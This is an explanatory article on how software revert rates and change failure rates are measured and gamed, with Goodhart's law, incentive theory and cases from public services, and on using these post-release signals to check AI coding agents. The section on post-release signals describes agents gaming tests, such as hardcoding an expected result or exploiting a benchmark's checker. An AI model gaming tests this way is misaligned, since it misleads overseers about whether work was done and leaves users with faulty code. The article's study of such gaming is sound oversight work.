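# How revert rates and change failure rates get gamed once they are monitored, and what AI coding agents change

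## What do revert rate and change failure rate measure?

Revert rate and change failure rate measure how often a software change goes wrong after a team has accepted it. Revert rate is the share of accepted changes that someone undoes within a stated period. Change failure rate is the share of releases that need immediate intervention. Engineering managers use both to judge how well teams deliver software. Now that AI systems write and submit code with little supervision, some researchers and consultants also want to use such figures to check that code after it is accepted.

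Both rates depend on what people record when something breaks, so either can fall without the software becoming less faulty. There is little evidence that software teams deliberately lower the rates this way, and much of the discussion relies on models and practitioners' accounts.

### One faulty change

Suppose an online shop changes how it calculates delivery charges. A developer writes the code and submits it as a pull request (PR), a proposed change that colleagues can review. A reviewer approves it, and the developer merges it into the team's shared codebase. The change reaches customers only at deployment, when the team puts the new version, often with several other merged changes, onto the servers that run the shop.

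The new code charges delivery twice on orders paid with a gift card. Complaints arrive, and the engineer on duty opens an incident, a record of a disruption to the running service that usually carries a severity level. The team can do a rollback, which restores the previous version of the shop and also removes every other change in that deployment. It can revert the change by adding a commit (a recorded set of edits) that undoes the earlier one, and then deploy the result. Or it can fix forward, which means leaving the change in place and repairing it with another. Engineers call an urgent repair a hotfix. If few customers use gift cards, the team may leave the repair for the next release.

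The same customers have already paid twice whichever remedy the shop chooses, but each remedy leaves a different record. A revert leaves a commit whose message normally starts with the word "Revert". A rollback leaves an old version number in the deployment log and no trace in the code. A fix forward looks like any other change unless somebody labels it. Only the revert adds to the shop's revert rate, while change failure rate is supposed to count every urgent remedy. A revert can also raise the revert rate without affecting the change failure rate, as when a developer merges a change and reverts it an hour later, before any deployment.

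### DORA's five metrics

The usual definition of change failure rate comes from the DevOps Research and Assessment programme (DORA), which has surveyed software professionals since 2014. *DORA's software delivery performance metrics* (Harvey) sets out five measures in two groups. In these measures, "production" means the live system that customers use.

| Metric | Group | Definition |
|---|---|---|
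| Change lead time | Throughput | Time from committing a change to version control to deploying it in production |
| Deployment frequency | Throughput | Number of deployments in a given period, or the time between them |
| Failed deployment recovery time | Throughput | Time to recover from a deployment that fails and requires immediate intervention |
| Change fail rate | Instability | Share of deployments that require immediate intervention afterwards, likely a rollback or hotfix |
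| Deployment rework rate | Instability | Share of deployments that nobody planned and that result from an incident in production |

"Change fail rate" is DORA's current name for change failure rate. A deployment counts as a failure if it needs an urgent fix. In remarks published by DX, a developer-analytics company, DORA's lead counts a change as failed if the team has to roll it back immediately or push out a hotfix, but not if it has a known bug that can wait for the next release. The gift-card bug is therefore a failure if the shop hurries out a repair on Monday, but not if it leaves the bug until Friday's release. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2024) adds that a problem counts only once it reaches production, where users can experience it, so a fault that the team's own checks catch earlier is not a failure.

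*How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (Alenezi, 2026), a computer simulation of a software team, defines change failure rate as F/N and rework rate as R/N, where N is the number of deployments, F is the number that failed, and R is the number that were unplanned repairs. It also measures failure intensity, the number of failed deployments per week, because a rise in N alone can lower F/N. Suppose a team makes 20 deployments in four weeks and two fail. The team responds to one failure with a rollback and to the other with a hotfix, which counts as one of the 20 deployments. Change failure rate is 10%, and failure intensity is half a failure per week. Rework rate is 5%, because the simulation counts only the hotfix as a rework deployment.

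DORA's first study, in 2014, measured deployment frequency, lead time, mean time to recover and change failure rate. Harvey (2026), in *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics*, recounts that change failure rate did not correlate significantly enough with the other three to form a single construct with them, so the researchers defined "IT performance" without it. A year later they sorted all four measures into throughput and stability. In 2023 they replaced mean time to recover with failed deployment recovery time, because the old measure mixed failures caused by software changes with outages from external causes, such as a data centre going down.

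By 2024 DORA reported a strong correlation between change failure rate and the other measures, but the four still did not pass the statistical tests for combining them into one factor. The researchers had long suspected that change failure rate was a proxy for rework, so they added a survey question about unplanned deployments that address a user-facing bug. The answers correlated with change failure rate strongly enough for the two to form a reliable stability factor. The researchers moved recovery time to throughput. The five-metric set is still current. *Quick Check updates* (Harvey, 2026) describes the addition of rework rate to DORA's self-assessment tool in April.

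The 2024 results also show that change failure rate does not always track the other metrics. DORA sorted respondents into four clusters, and the "high" cluster had a change failure rate of 20%, compared with 10% for the "medium" cluster. The researchers gave the "high" label to the faster group and said openly that this was a choice.

These are all survey answers. DORA's *Survey Questions* asks people to estimate what percentage of changes degrade the service and then need a hotfix, rollback, fix forward or patch. Some respondents may read the figure off a dashboard; others presumably guess. The question also asks about changes, although the metric is defined in terms of deployments. A team that ships ten changes in each deployment, and had one bad change in its last ten deployments, could honestly answer 1% (of changes) or 10% (of deployments).

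### How tools arrive at a number

Software can compute the rates without anyone guessing, but it counts only failures that leave a visible record, and people decide whether to create that record.

Revert rate is usually measured from commit messages. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, followed 26,283 merged pull requests from public repositories for 90 days each, some by people and some by five commercial AI products. For each one, Kraishan found the file it had changed most and flagged any later commit to that file whose message looked like a revert. By this method, 11.5% of the human changes were reverted, compared with 6.1% for OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% for Devin. Kraishan acknowledges that the method misses silent rewrites, where someone replaces the faulty code without calling it a revert. The method may also overcount, because the procedure as described doesn't check that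 a flagged commit reverts the pull request being followed. On a busy file, the commit could be undoing somebody else's work.

Measuring change failure rate requires linking deployments to signs of trouble, which vendors look for in different places. *Change Failure Detection*, from the monitoring vendor Datadog, describes a tool that compares version numbers or commit identifiers. If a team deploys V1, V2, V3 and then V1 again, the tool labels the last deployment a rollback and marks V2, the first deployment after the restored version, as the failure. This is reasonable, but it marks the wrong deployment if V3 was faulty and the team went back two versions to be safe.

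Version order can't identify a fix forward, because it is a new version like any other. To detect these fixes, Datadog's default rules search for pull request titles in the "Revert" style and for the word "hotfix" in titles, labels or branch names. If an engineer titles an urgent repair "Adjust delivery totals", it triggers neither rule, and the faulty deployment isn't counted as a failure. Teams can change the rules, and they can correct mistakes in either direction by manually marking a deployment as failed or stable. If a change and its revert ship in the same deployment, Datadog doesn't record a failure, which fits DORA's definition because the fault never reached a user.

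The open-source tool Apache DevLake starts from incidents instead. Its *DORA* page says the tool divides the number of deployments with linked incidents by the total number of deployments, so two affected deployments out of five give a rate of 40%. Its published query counts a deployment once however many incidents it caused, and it looks only for issues of the type "INCIDENT". The people who set up the tool choose which records count as deployments and which as incidents. After that, whoever files a problem decides whether it counts. The gift-card fault affects the rate only if it is filed as an incident rather than an ordinary bug. If the tracker holds no incidents, DevLake's dashboard shows a notice to check the data instead of a perfect score, but a single recorded incident is enough to remove that notice.

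A third product infers failure from the work that follows a deployment. According to Uplevel's *What is Change Failure Rate?*, a deployment succeeds if no repair work comes after it, and deployments that contain only repairs are left out of the calculation. If 8 of 100 deployments fail and 8 others only repair them, the failure rate is 8% when all deployments are counted and 8.7% (8 out of 92) when the repairs are left out. The gap is small here but grows with the number of repairs, and it arises even when no one is gaming the metric.

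### From defect to recorded failure

Under all these methods, a defect affects the rate only if it shows up in use and someone notices it and reports it to the team. Someone must then class the problem as a failure, and a person or rule must link it to the change that caused it.

An invented example gives a sense of the size of the loss. A team makes 100 deployments in a quarter and 12 of them really fail, badly enough to need urgent repair. Two of the failures hit a page that few people visit, and nobody notices. The other 10 all reach the team as reports. The engineers on duty class 8 of those as incidents and treat 2 as routine bugs. For 6 of the 8, somebody works out which deployment was responsible and records the link; the remaining 2 happened on an afternoon with several deployments, and nobody sorts them out. The dashboard shows 6%, and the true rate is 12%:

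12% × (10/12 noticed) × (8/10 classed) × (6/8 linked) = 6%

Apache DevLake's benchmark bands place the team among "high performers" at 6% and "medium" ones at 12%, even though no one in the example has cheated.

The same arithmetic makes a trend in the recorded rate hard to interpret. If the team installs better monitoring and notices all 12 failures, and the later shares don't change, the recorded rate rises to 7.2% although the software is no worse. If real failures rise by a third, to 16, but the share that engineers class as incidents falls from 80% to 60%, the recorded rate stays at 6%.

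Losses begin even earlier, because many defects surface late or never. In Alenezi's simulation, 30% of the defects that reach production cause trouble at once. A quarter of the rest surface later, after 80 working hours on average, and the team corrects them with unplanned deployments that count as rework. Out of 100 such defects, roughly 30 appear immediately, 17 or 18 appear later, and more than half never surface. Alenezi chose these values because they were plausible and did not measure them in any company, so they only illustrate the mechanism, including how much the observation period matters. For field studies, Alenezi proposes attributing a failure to a deployment if it occurs within seven days. Under the simulation's assumptions about delay, around six in ten of the late defects would surface after that window. Kraishan's 90 days would catch nearly all of them, but the figure would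 arrive a quarter late.

Errors can also add failures. If a team puts the "hotfix" label on an urgent feature for a large customer, a rule that searches for the label will mark the previous deployment as failed. If a tool attributes Monday's fault to Tuesday's deployment, the team's overall rate stays the same, because the failure is still counted once. But when comparing changes by people with changes by AI systems, a wrong link is worse than a missing one, because it moves the failure from one group to the other.

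### Why look at signals from after release?

That comparison matters because of coding agents, which are AI systems that edit a codebase, run its tests and submit changes with little step-by-step direction. An agent can produce gamed work, which satisfies the test, the reviewer or the score without accomplishing the task. Suppose the shop asks an agent to fix the gift-card fault, and the test suite checks only one order, which should cost £44. The agent could add a line that returns £44 for that order, so that the test passes but customers still pay twice.

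*Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026), a synthesis of research on AI-written software, gives several reasons to treat a passed test as weak evidence. On SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of very long programming tasks, researchers observed agents exploiting the checking procedure in 13.8% of attempts. Tests can also reject correct code. When OpenAI audited 138 tasks that one of the strongest models had not consistently solved in a widely used coding benchmark, it found material problems in the tests or task descriptions of 59.4% of them. The tests that agents write for themselves don't necessarily help. One study in Bhati's survey found that many of these tests print values for inspection more than they check that the values are right.

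An agent can rerun the tests it has been given until they pass, but it can't check its code against next month's customers, whose orders will include combinations no one thought to test. The case for using rollbacks, incidents and bug reports is that they come from this later use, so they are partly independent of the tests. Bhati proposes an "escaped-failure rate" for agents, which would count agent-associated changes that lead to a rollback, an incident, a security finding or a defect after release. Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, recommends watching DORA's stability metrics, especially rework rate, as an early warning of unchecked AI-assisted development.

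Neither Bhati nor Thoughtworks tested whether their proposals work, since Bhati ran no new experiments and Thoughtworks is giving advice. Kraishan measured reverts of agents' changes on a large scale but did not examine whether the reverted changes involved gaming, so the gap between Codex and Devin could reflect differences in the tasks people gave them as easily as differences in gaming. In the gift-card case, the agent's false repair leaves the shop no worse than before, because customers were already paying twice. An engineer who sees the complaints continue may well reopen the old incident without marking the agent's deployment as a failure.

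## Does judging people by a failure rate distort it?

A failure rate can be wrong even when everyone who contributes to it is honest. If managers also use the rate to judge their engineers, the engineers gain a reason to keep failures off the record. Social scientists have described this problem since the 1970s, with well-known cases in hospitals, schools and police forces, mostly where people stood to lose money or their jobs. There is much less evidence from software.

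### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

In the early 1970s, central banks in several countries tried to control inflation by setting targets for monetary quantities that had been stably related to it. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, recount that in most cases the relationship broke down once the quantity became a target. The economist Charles Goodhart commented at a 1975 conference in Sydney that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for control purposes.

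In a later account, reposted as *goodharts law* (2018), Goodhart says he meant this as "a humorous, throwaway line". He also admits that the relationships might have weakened anyway, because 1973 and 1974 brought an oil shock, high inflation and a property crash. But he was struck that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the quantities that central banks had chosen as targets.

The social scientist Donald Campbell made a similar claim about public statistics, arguably before Goodhart did. He wrote that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to corrupt the process it is supposed to monitor (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). In software, an engineer corrupts the indicator when she files an outage as a routine bug. If she instead puts off a necessary but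 risky repair because a failed deployment would count against her, the indicator stays accurate but has corrupted the process.

The familiar version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), which is about the auditing of British universities. Her sentence is easier to remember than the other two, but it implies that a measure goes from good to bad all at once. In Campbell's version the distortion is a matter of degree, which suits failure rates better. A rate that misses a tenth of failures because engineers want to look good is distorted, but a manager can still learn something from it.

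### Four ways a low rate can mislead

Manheim and Garrabrant separate four mechanisms that people tend to lump together as Goodhart's law. In each, someone uses a metric in place of a goal they can't observe directly. Here the goal is to have few real failures, and the metric is the recorded failure rate.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose 20 teams each make 20 deployments a quarter, and each deployment has a 10% chance of failing. A team has about a 12% chance of having no failures that quarter, so two or three of the 20 teams will typically report a perfect score. A manager who rewards those teams is rewarding luck, and should expect them to average two failures each next quarter. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI systems, considers this variant the easiest to deal with because Bayesian statistics can correct for it. In practice, this means moving each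 team's figure towards the average, and moving it further when the team has made few deployments. Manheim and Garrabrant argue that nobody can avoid the effect entirely, because selecting on an imperfect metric always selects some of its error too.

The size of the problem depends on how the metric's errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a metric as the goal plus an error, M = G + ξ. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the effect is very weak. If huge errors are common enough (technically, if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's), a higher metric goes with a worse result among the best scores. A failure rate can't fall below zero, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly, but something similar could happen. A ranking by failure rate is still roughly right when every team fails to record a few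 incidents, but if three teams out of 20 record almost nothing, those three will rank best however faulty their software is.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when someone pushes a metric beyond the range where it worked. A manager may notice that teams with a failure rate of 8% run more reliable services than teams at 15%, and then demand 1%. The teams at 8% got there through better testing, but the quickest way to reach 1% may be to stop deploying anything risky, including overdue security upgrades. The rate would still be accurate, but it would no longer indicate a reliable service.

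In *causal* Goodhart, the manager's own action breaks the link between recorded failures and actual ones. Suppose a manager is tired of trivial incidents and requires a senior engineer to approve each one before anyone can open it. The team then records fewer incidents, but its deployments fail as often as before. No one has to be dishonest for this to happen, and the manager may have had a good reason for the rule.

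*Adversarial* Goodhart, which is what most people mean by gaming, involves people whose aims differ from the manager's. An engineer who hopes for promotion might describe an outage as a "performance investigation". Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish people who had their own aims all along from people whose aims the manager changed by offering a reward. They call the second case a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that colonial authorities in India paid for dead cobras and some people bred cobras to collect the money. Such a reward can also raise a failure rate. If the shop paid engineers for every incident they resolved, it would probably soon have many small incidents.

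These mechanisms often operate together. If a team's rate falls from 12% to 6% after a manager starts monitoring it, the cause could be better software, chance, more cautious deployment, a new approval rule or false labels, and the rate alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

### Why relabelling can pay better than prevention

The economic theory of such choices comes largely from Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. They model an employer who wants several things from an employee but sees only imperfect signals of the work. The employee chooses a list of efforts, t, which produces signals x = μ(t) + ε, where ε is random error. In the simplest contract, the wage is αᵀx + β, a fixed sum β plus a payment α for each unit of each signal. The employee then chooses the efforts that maximise

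αᵀμ(t) − C(t),

which is the expected reward minus C, the personal cost of the effort. The employer's benefit, B(t), does not appear in that expression. The employee therefore puts effort into whatever moves the signals cheaply, whether or not the employer gains from it. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that the model covers activities that the employer doesn't want at all but that still affect the measure, such as manipulating accounting figures.

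Relabelling failures is an activity of this kind. Suppose the online shop rewards a team for each failure it cuts from the recorded total. Preventing a failure takes 20 hours of extra testing, and relabelling one as a routine bug takes an hour of paperwork. Both cut the total by one and earn the same reward, so relabelling saves the team 19 hours. A larger reward doesn't change this, because it applies equally to both.

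The reward may still do some good. Suppose the team would normally have 10 failures in a quarter, 4 of them ambiguous enough to relabel. For simplicity, assume the team cares only about hours and rewards.

| Reward for each failure fewer | Relabelled | Prevented | Recorded failures | Real failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Worth 10 hours of work | 4 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Worth 25 hours of work | 4 | 6 | 0 | 4 |

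A reward worth 10 hours makes relabelling worth the effort but not prevention, so the record improves by 40% and customers notice no difference. A reward worth 25 hours makes prevention worthwhile too, and real failures fall by more than half. The record is then at its most misleading, because it shows no failures, yet customers are better off than ever. Distortion and improvement can happen together, so proof of one doesn't rule out the other.

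Holmstrom and Milgrom's main result is that a fixed wage, with no reward for measured performance, can be the best contract even when good measures exist for part of the job. The case for rewarding one activity weakens as the other activities competing for the same person's attention get harder to measure. In their example, teachers paid by their pupils' test scores may neglect curiosity and creative thinking in favour of the narrow skills on the test. In software, a reward for a low failure rate competes with duties that are harder to count, such as reporting problems candidly or fixing old code that nobody wants to touch. Holmstrom (2018), in slides for a Nobel lecture, also says that low or no incentive may be best when an important task is hard to measure.

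An employer can also restrict what employees may do. Holmstrom and Milgrom treat such restrictions as a substitute for rewards, and expect employers to use them heavily where performance is hard to assess. The shop could keep its bonus but have someone who doesn't receive it decide severity.

Even without such a rule, other things can deter relabelling. In the example, the team will prefer prevention if the expected penalty for relabelling is worth more than 19 hours. If an audit catches one false label in ten, the penalty for each one caught must be worth more than 190 hours. If it catches half, the penalty only needs to exceed 38 hours. Professional norms have a similar effect, since an engineer may be ashamed of every false label they file. Relabelling can also delay repairs, because engineers use the incident record to coordinate them, and nobody might be woken at night to fix an outage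 recorded as a routine bug.

Customer complaints also make it harder to hide a failure by relabelling it. Customers who have paid twice for delivery will complain whatever label the engineers choose, and the support desk will have its own count of the complaints. This protection is weakest for faults that customers can't see. If the shop overcharged everyone by a penny, the engineers could probably relabel that failure without being challenged.

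### Measured, visible, targeted or paid

The motive to game a failure rate depends on what managers do with it. A tool might calculate the shop's failure rate without anyone outside the team looking at it. Managers might look at it without setting a target. They might set a target, such as 5% by December. Or they might tie pay, promotion, budgets or jobs to the result.

Campbell's comparison of voting and census figures in Chicago bears on the weakest of these conditions. Officials took elaborate precautions to keep voting honest and very few to protect the census, yet people distrusted the voting figures and widely trusted the census. Campbell thought they were right. Votes had long decided who got jobs, money and power, while until recently hardly anyone had used census figures for political decisions. This is one observer's judgement of two data sources, so it is weak evidence, but it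 suggests that collecting a number does little harm until something depends on it.

Some software teams monitor their failure rate without setting a target. In *DORA Metrics*, the software engineer Jacob Kaplan-Moss describes a product team that counted user-facing bugs, security problems and incidents as failures, and watched its change failure rate only for upward drift. He also describes a reliability group that monitored the rates of about a dozen teams and each quarter helped the teams with the worst rates lower them. Offering help presumably gave teams less reason to hide failures, although some engineers may see it as punishment. Kaplan-Moss mentions no gaming in either case, but he doesn't describe any check for it.

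In DORA's guide to its metrics, Harvey lists "setting metrics as a goal" among the common pitfalls and says that blanket demands, such as ordering every application to deploy several times a day by the end of the year, make gaming more likely. The guide also advises against using the metrics to compete with other teams. Kaplan-Moss recommends measuring for several quarters before setting a target, if a team needs one at all, because in his experience premature targets don't work. He mentions a security team with a target of less than 1%, counting only security issues in changes it had worked on, and he thought even that was far too high. If a team makes 50 changes in a quarter, one failure is 2%, so a target below 1% allows no failures. One doubtful case would then decide whether the team met its target, and the team would have a strong reason to argue about it.

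Harvey and Kaplan-Moss have seen a lot of software teams, and their advice is consistent with the theory. But neither gives an example of engineers falsifying a failure rate to meet a target, or measures how often this happens.

### The DevOps badge study

A field study at a large multinational company comes closer to testing the effect of visibility. The company wanted its teams to adopt more DevOps, the practice of combining software development with the running of live systems. In January 2019 it introduced badges for practices such as automating deployments and running tests on every build, and displayed them publicly on each project's home page. The badges went to teams rather than individuals, and the company told its developers that they were optional. In *Achievement Unlocked*, Ayoup, Costa and Shihab (2022) studied the badges' effect on 333 established projects.

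For five of the nine badges, they could work out which projects would already have qualified in 2018. For each of these badges, they fitted a trend to the monthly number of qualifying projects and tested whether its level or slope changed when the badges arrived. They also allowed for written guidelines that the company had published six months earlier. In the year after the badges arrived, the number of projects with automated deployment rose by more than 60%, and the number running automated tests on each build rose by more than 75%. Automated checks after deployment rose by more than 650%, though from a low base. Releasing mostly from a single branch of the code, which was already common, did not change significantly.

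The badges therefore seem to have changed what teams did, although there was no comparison group of projects without badges. It is much less clear whether the software improved. Ayoup and colleagues compared 10 measures of delivery, quality and output before and after teams earned badges in each of six categories. Only 7 of the 60 comparisons showed a significant change, and about 3 would do so by chance at the usual 5% threshold if the badges had no effect. After earning the testing badges, teams devoted a larger share of their commits to fixing bugs, but produced fewer commits and pull requests per developer. The researchers acknowledge that more bug fixing could mean either more bugs or more diligence. The success rate of automated builds did not change significantly.

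Some badges were easy to earn. The badge for reviewed pull requests required comments from colleagues on at least 10% of them, so a team could merge nine out of ten without comments and still qualify. Another badge required all unit tests (small automated tests of individual parts of the code) to finish within five minutes. One developer asked how a team was supposed to run all its tests without affecting that metric. A team could keep the badge by deleting slow tests, but the study doesn't report that anyone did.

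Ayoup and colleagues also invited 600 developers to take a survey, and 45 replied. About 73% of them found the badges helpful. Only three said an incentive from management had motivated them. One complained that people were collecting badges "for the sake of getting it to show off", and another felt forced to keep the metrics right even though the scheme was voluntary. Visibility alone can evidently feel like pressure. With a response rate of 7.5%, the survey can't show how common either reaction was.

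The study is good evidence that developers respond to a public score that earns them no money. But it did not measure change failure rate, and the researchers didn't inspect projects to see whether teams had earned their badges honestly. It also doesn't show whether developers would respond to a public failure rate by preventing failures or by hiding them. Badges reward visible activity, but a team can also lower its failure rate by not reporting failures. Settling the question would require comparing a team's recorded failures with an independent count, before and after managers began using the rate. DORA's advice, Kaplan-Moss's examples and the badge study don't include such a comparison.

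### Hospitals, schools and police

Public services provide better evidence, because outsiders have sometimes been able to check official figures against a second source. In the 2000s, the English health service set targets for how quickly emergency departments should see patients. Thomas and Uminsky summarise a 2006 case study by Bevan and Hood, who described a system that "combined targets with an element of terror". According to official figures, emergency departments saw 90% of patients within four hours, a failure rate of 10%. In a survey of patients, only 69% said they were seen within four hours, a failure rate of 31%.

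Deliberate falsification may not explain the whole gap. Patients can misremember a wait, and they may count from when they came through the front door, while the hospital counts from registration. The comparison also doesn't show whether waits were getting shorter, since hospitals could have made real progress and exaggerated it, as in the bonus example. But the case study describes behaviour that bad memory can't easily explain. Some hospitals left patients waiting in queues of ambulances. Others put stretchers in hallways and called them beds. Some cancelled scheduled operations to move staff to the emergency department, which may have really shortened emergency waits while making other patients wait longer.

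A target for access to family doctors caused a different problem. *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* cites a survey in which 30% of patients said their practice wouldn't let them book an appointment three or more working days ahead. A practice that takes no advance bookings will show no long waits in its appointment diary. The article describes most health indicators as "tin openers rather than dials" because they are useful for starting an investigation but don't give a complete answer.

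*Targets, inspections, and transparency* reports that a parliamentary committee also found many examples of gaming and of inaccurate data behind public-service targets. The article likens a fully published target to a speed camera with a sign that gives its operating hours and the speed that triggers it. Software teams have a similar problem. Engineers need to know the definition of a failure to classify failures consistently, but if they know that the word "hotfix" marks a deployment as failed, they can avoid using it.

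The closest parallel to relabelling an incident comes from policing. Campbell described American police departments under pressure over their clearance rates, the share of crimes they solved. Some officers didn't record complaints, or waited to record them until they had solved the crime. He also cited several studies of President Nixon's crackdown on crime and concluded that its main effect was to corrupt the crime statistics. Police recorded fewer crimes and moved others into less serious categories, much as an engineer might downgrade an outage. Campbell said his evidence on corrupted indicators was mostly anecdotal, though he considered the findings about the crackdown well documented.

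In an experiment in Texarkana, contractors who taught struggling pupils earned money according to the pupils' gains on a test, so they taught them the answers to questions on the final test. When an outside evaluator discovered this, the contractors replied that raising the score on that test was exactly what they had agreed to do. Thomas and Uminsky also cite the bank Wells Fargo, where managers put intense pressure on staff to sell customers additional products and employees opened 3.5 million fraudulent accounts.

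In most of these cases people faced both a target and a serious consequence, so we can't tell how much distortion the target alone would have caused. We can be fairly confident that targets tied to pay or survival distort the figures, and less confident about targets alone. There are reasons to expect some distortion when managers merely see the figures, but little proof. Managers can be under pressure too. HEPI's *When university metrics backfire* (2026), from a British higher-education think tank, describes gaming both by academics trying to survive in demanding systems and by managers trying to improve their institution's results. An engineering manager whose bonus depends on the failure rate is therefore a poor choice to check the labels.

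The sizes of these effects don't carry over to software. Missing a target at a software company rarely threatens anyone's career in the way that the health service's targets did, and engineers who hide a fault may be the ones called at night to fix it. A failed deployment also usually leaves logs, later commits and messages to the support desk, whereas a complaint that a police officer doesn't write down may leave no other record. But software teams largely decide how many deployments they make, so they can also change the rate that way, an option emergency departments don't have.

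Thomas and Uminsky note that after some American teachers and principals altered pupils' test scores, honest teachers who later taught those pupils risked dismissal because the scores appeared to fall. The same problem could probably arise on a software team. If the previous team leader recorded only half of the failures and the new one records them all, the recorded failure rate will double even though the software hasn't changed, and the new leader will have to explain why.

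## What do revert counts miss when teams fix forward?

A team can lower its revert rate, without mislabelling anything, by repairing faulty changes instead of undoing them. Engineers often have good reasons to do that, but the revert rate falls even if the team merges as many faulty changes as before.

### Five responses to one fault

The shop that charged delivery twice on gift-card orders could revert the change, roll back the deployment or hurry out a hotfix. If the new code sits behind a feature flag, a setting that turns part of the running shop on or off without a deployment, the engineers could also just switch it off. Or a developer might rewrite the delivery code weeks later for some other reason and remove the fault along the way, perhaps without knowing it was there. Under DORA's definitions, these responses count as follows:

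| Response | Revert rate | Change failure rate | Deployment rework rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revert the change and deploy the result | Counts | Counts if the fault reached customers and was urgent | Counts if the deployment was unplanned and followed an incident |
| Roll back to the previous version | Doesn't count | Counts | Depends on whether the team treats restoring an old version as a deployment |
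| Switch off the feature flag | Doesn't count | Should count, but tools can easily miss it | Doesn't count, because nobody deployed anything |
| Hurry out a hotfix | Doesn't count | Counts if someone labels it or links it to the fault | Counts if someone records it as unplanned |
| Rewrite the code in a later planned change | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |

Switching off a flag is an immediate intervention, so the deployment should count as a failure. But a tool that searches the deployment log for restored versions and hotfix labels will miss it. Unless an engineer opens an incident, none of the three rates will include the failure.

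The revert rate depends on two things: how many changes are faulty, and how many of the faulty ones the team undoes. If d is the share of changes that are faulty and u is the share of those that the team reverts, then, leaving aside reverts of sound changes,

revert rate = d × u.

If 10% of a team's changes are faulty and it reverts half of those, its revert rate is 5%. If it starts reverting only a fifth of them and patching the rest, the revert rate drops to 2%, but 10% of its changes are still faulty. The change failure rate should stay the same, because it also counts changes that need urgent hotfixes. Fixing forward lowers that rate only if the team also leaves its hotfixes unlabelled or lets the repair wait for a planned release.

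### When is fixing forward the right choice?

Sometimes a team can't safely restore the previous version. Suppose the shop's new version also moved its delivery charges into a new database table and deleted the old one, a change engineers call a data migration. By the time anyone notices the gift-card fault, the shop has stored 300 orders in the new table. The previous version needs the deleted table, so restoring that version could stop the whole shop from taking orders. The engineers could rebuild the old table and copy the 300 orders back, but a two-line repair to the new code is quicker and less likely to lose anything.

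Later changes can also make a faulty change hard to revert. If three colleagues have already merged code that relies on the new delivery calculation, removing the calculation would break their code. The team would have to revert four changes to remove one fault, and its revert rate would then overstate the problem. If the faulty change also closed a security hole, reverting it would reopen the hole.

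In other cases a revert would be safe and quick. Say 20 customers an hour pay with gift cards. Reverting the change and redeploying takes 15 minutes, so five more customers pay twice. Writing, reviewing and deploying a repair takes three hours, so 60 more do. If nothing depends on the new code, the slower option's only benefit to the shop is that the revert rate doesn't rise. The change failure rate is the same either way, and the repair makes recovery much slower.

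Real cases are often less clear, because engineers choose between reverting and fixing forward before they know how long a repair will take. An engineer who expects to find the bug in ten minutes and needs three hours has made a bad estimate, not gamed a metric. Whether a team can roll back also depends on earlier decisions. If the shop had kept the old table for a week after the migration, it could have rolled back. A team whose changes are always impossible to undo may just happen to get that kind of work, or it may have stopped preparing for rollbacks.

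For the same reason, a high revert rate can reflect good practice. If a team reverts suspicious changes at once and investigates afterwards, it will undo some harmless changes, but harmful ones will affect its customers for less time.

### Most repairs aren't reverts

Reverts make up a small share of repairs in ordinary software projects. Across 22 projects, *ReDef* (2025) counts about 430,000 reverts among 3.37 million fix-related commits, or roughly 13%. Many of the other fixes were presumably too small to justify a revert, so the remaining 87% isn't the share of serious failures that revert counts miss. But because reverts are a small share of fixes, a modest shift from reverting to patching could change the revert rate a lot while barely affecting the total number of repairs.

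Also, not every revert points to a defect. To build a collection of faulty changes, *ReDef* started with 6,257 reverted changes. It discarded about half, mostly because the developers hadn't given a specific enough reason for the revert.

Shimagaki, Kamei and colleagues found in *Why are Commits being Reverted?* (2016) that developers had reverted between 1% and 5% of commits in two proprietary and four open-source projects. *Impact of Tool Support in Patch Construction* (2018) gives lower figures for the Linux kernel, from 0.27% to 2.81% depending on the type of patch. The Linux study counts only reverts whose message identifies the commit they undo, because its researchers considered other corrections too hard to detect reliably. In that study, the median delay before a revert was 250 days for one type of patch and 20 days for another, so following each patch for only 90 days would miss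 more than half of the reverts of the slower type.

### Codex had the fewest reverts and the most fixes

Two studies from 2026 give opposite impressions of the same five coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Devin, GitHub's Copilot, Cursor and Anthropic's Claude Code. Both use AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests that agents opened on GitHub. Kraishan counted reverts within 90 days. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for fixes within 30 days.

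| Agent | Merged changes with a revert within 90 days | Merged changes with a verified fix within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 6.1% of 17,756 | 5.5% of 2,049 |
| Cursor | 11.4% of 946 | 5.2% of 153 |
| Devin | 14.5% of 2,185 | 3.7% of 1,519 |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% of 2,094 | 3.5% of 721 |
| Claude Code | 10.5% of 267 | 3.2% of 63 |

Codex has the lowest revert rate and the highest fix rate. Devin has the highest revert rate but a middling fix rate. The figures for Cursor and Claude Code are too uncertain to rank, since 3.2% of 63 pull requests is only two.

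Kraishan compared each agent with human developers. The revert rate was 6.1% for Codex's changes and 11.5% for people's. The odds of a revert, which are the share of changes reverted divided by the share not reverted, were half as high for Codex as for people (odds ratio 0.50, 95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.57). Devin's odds were 1.31 times those of people. The other three agents did not differ significantly from people.

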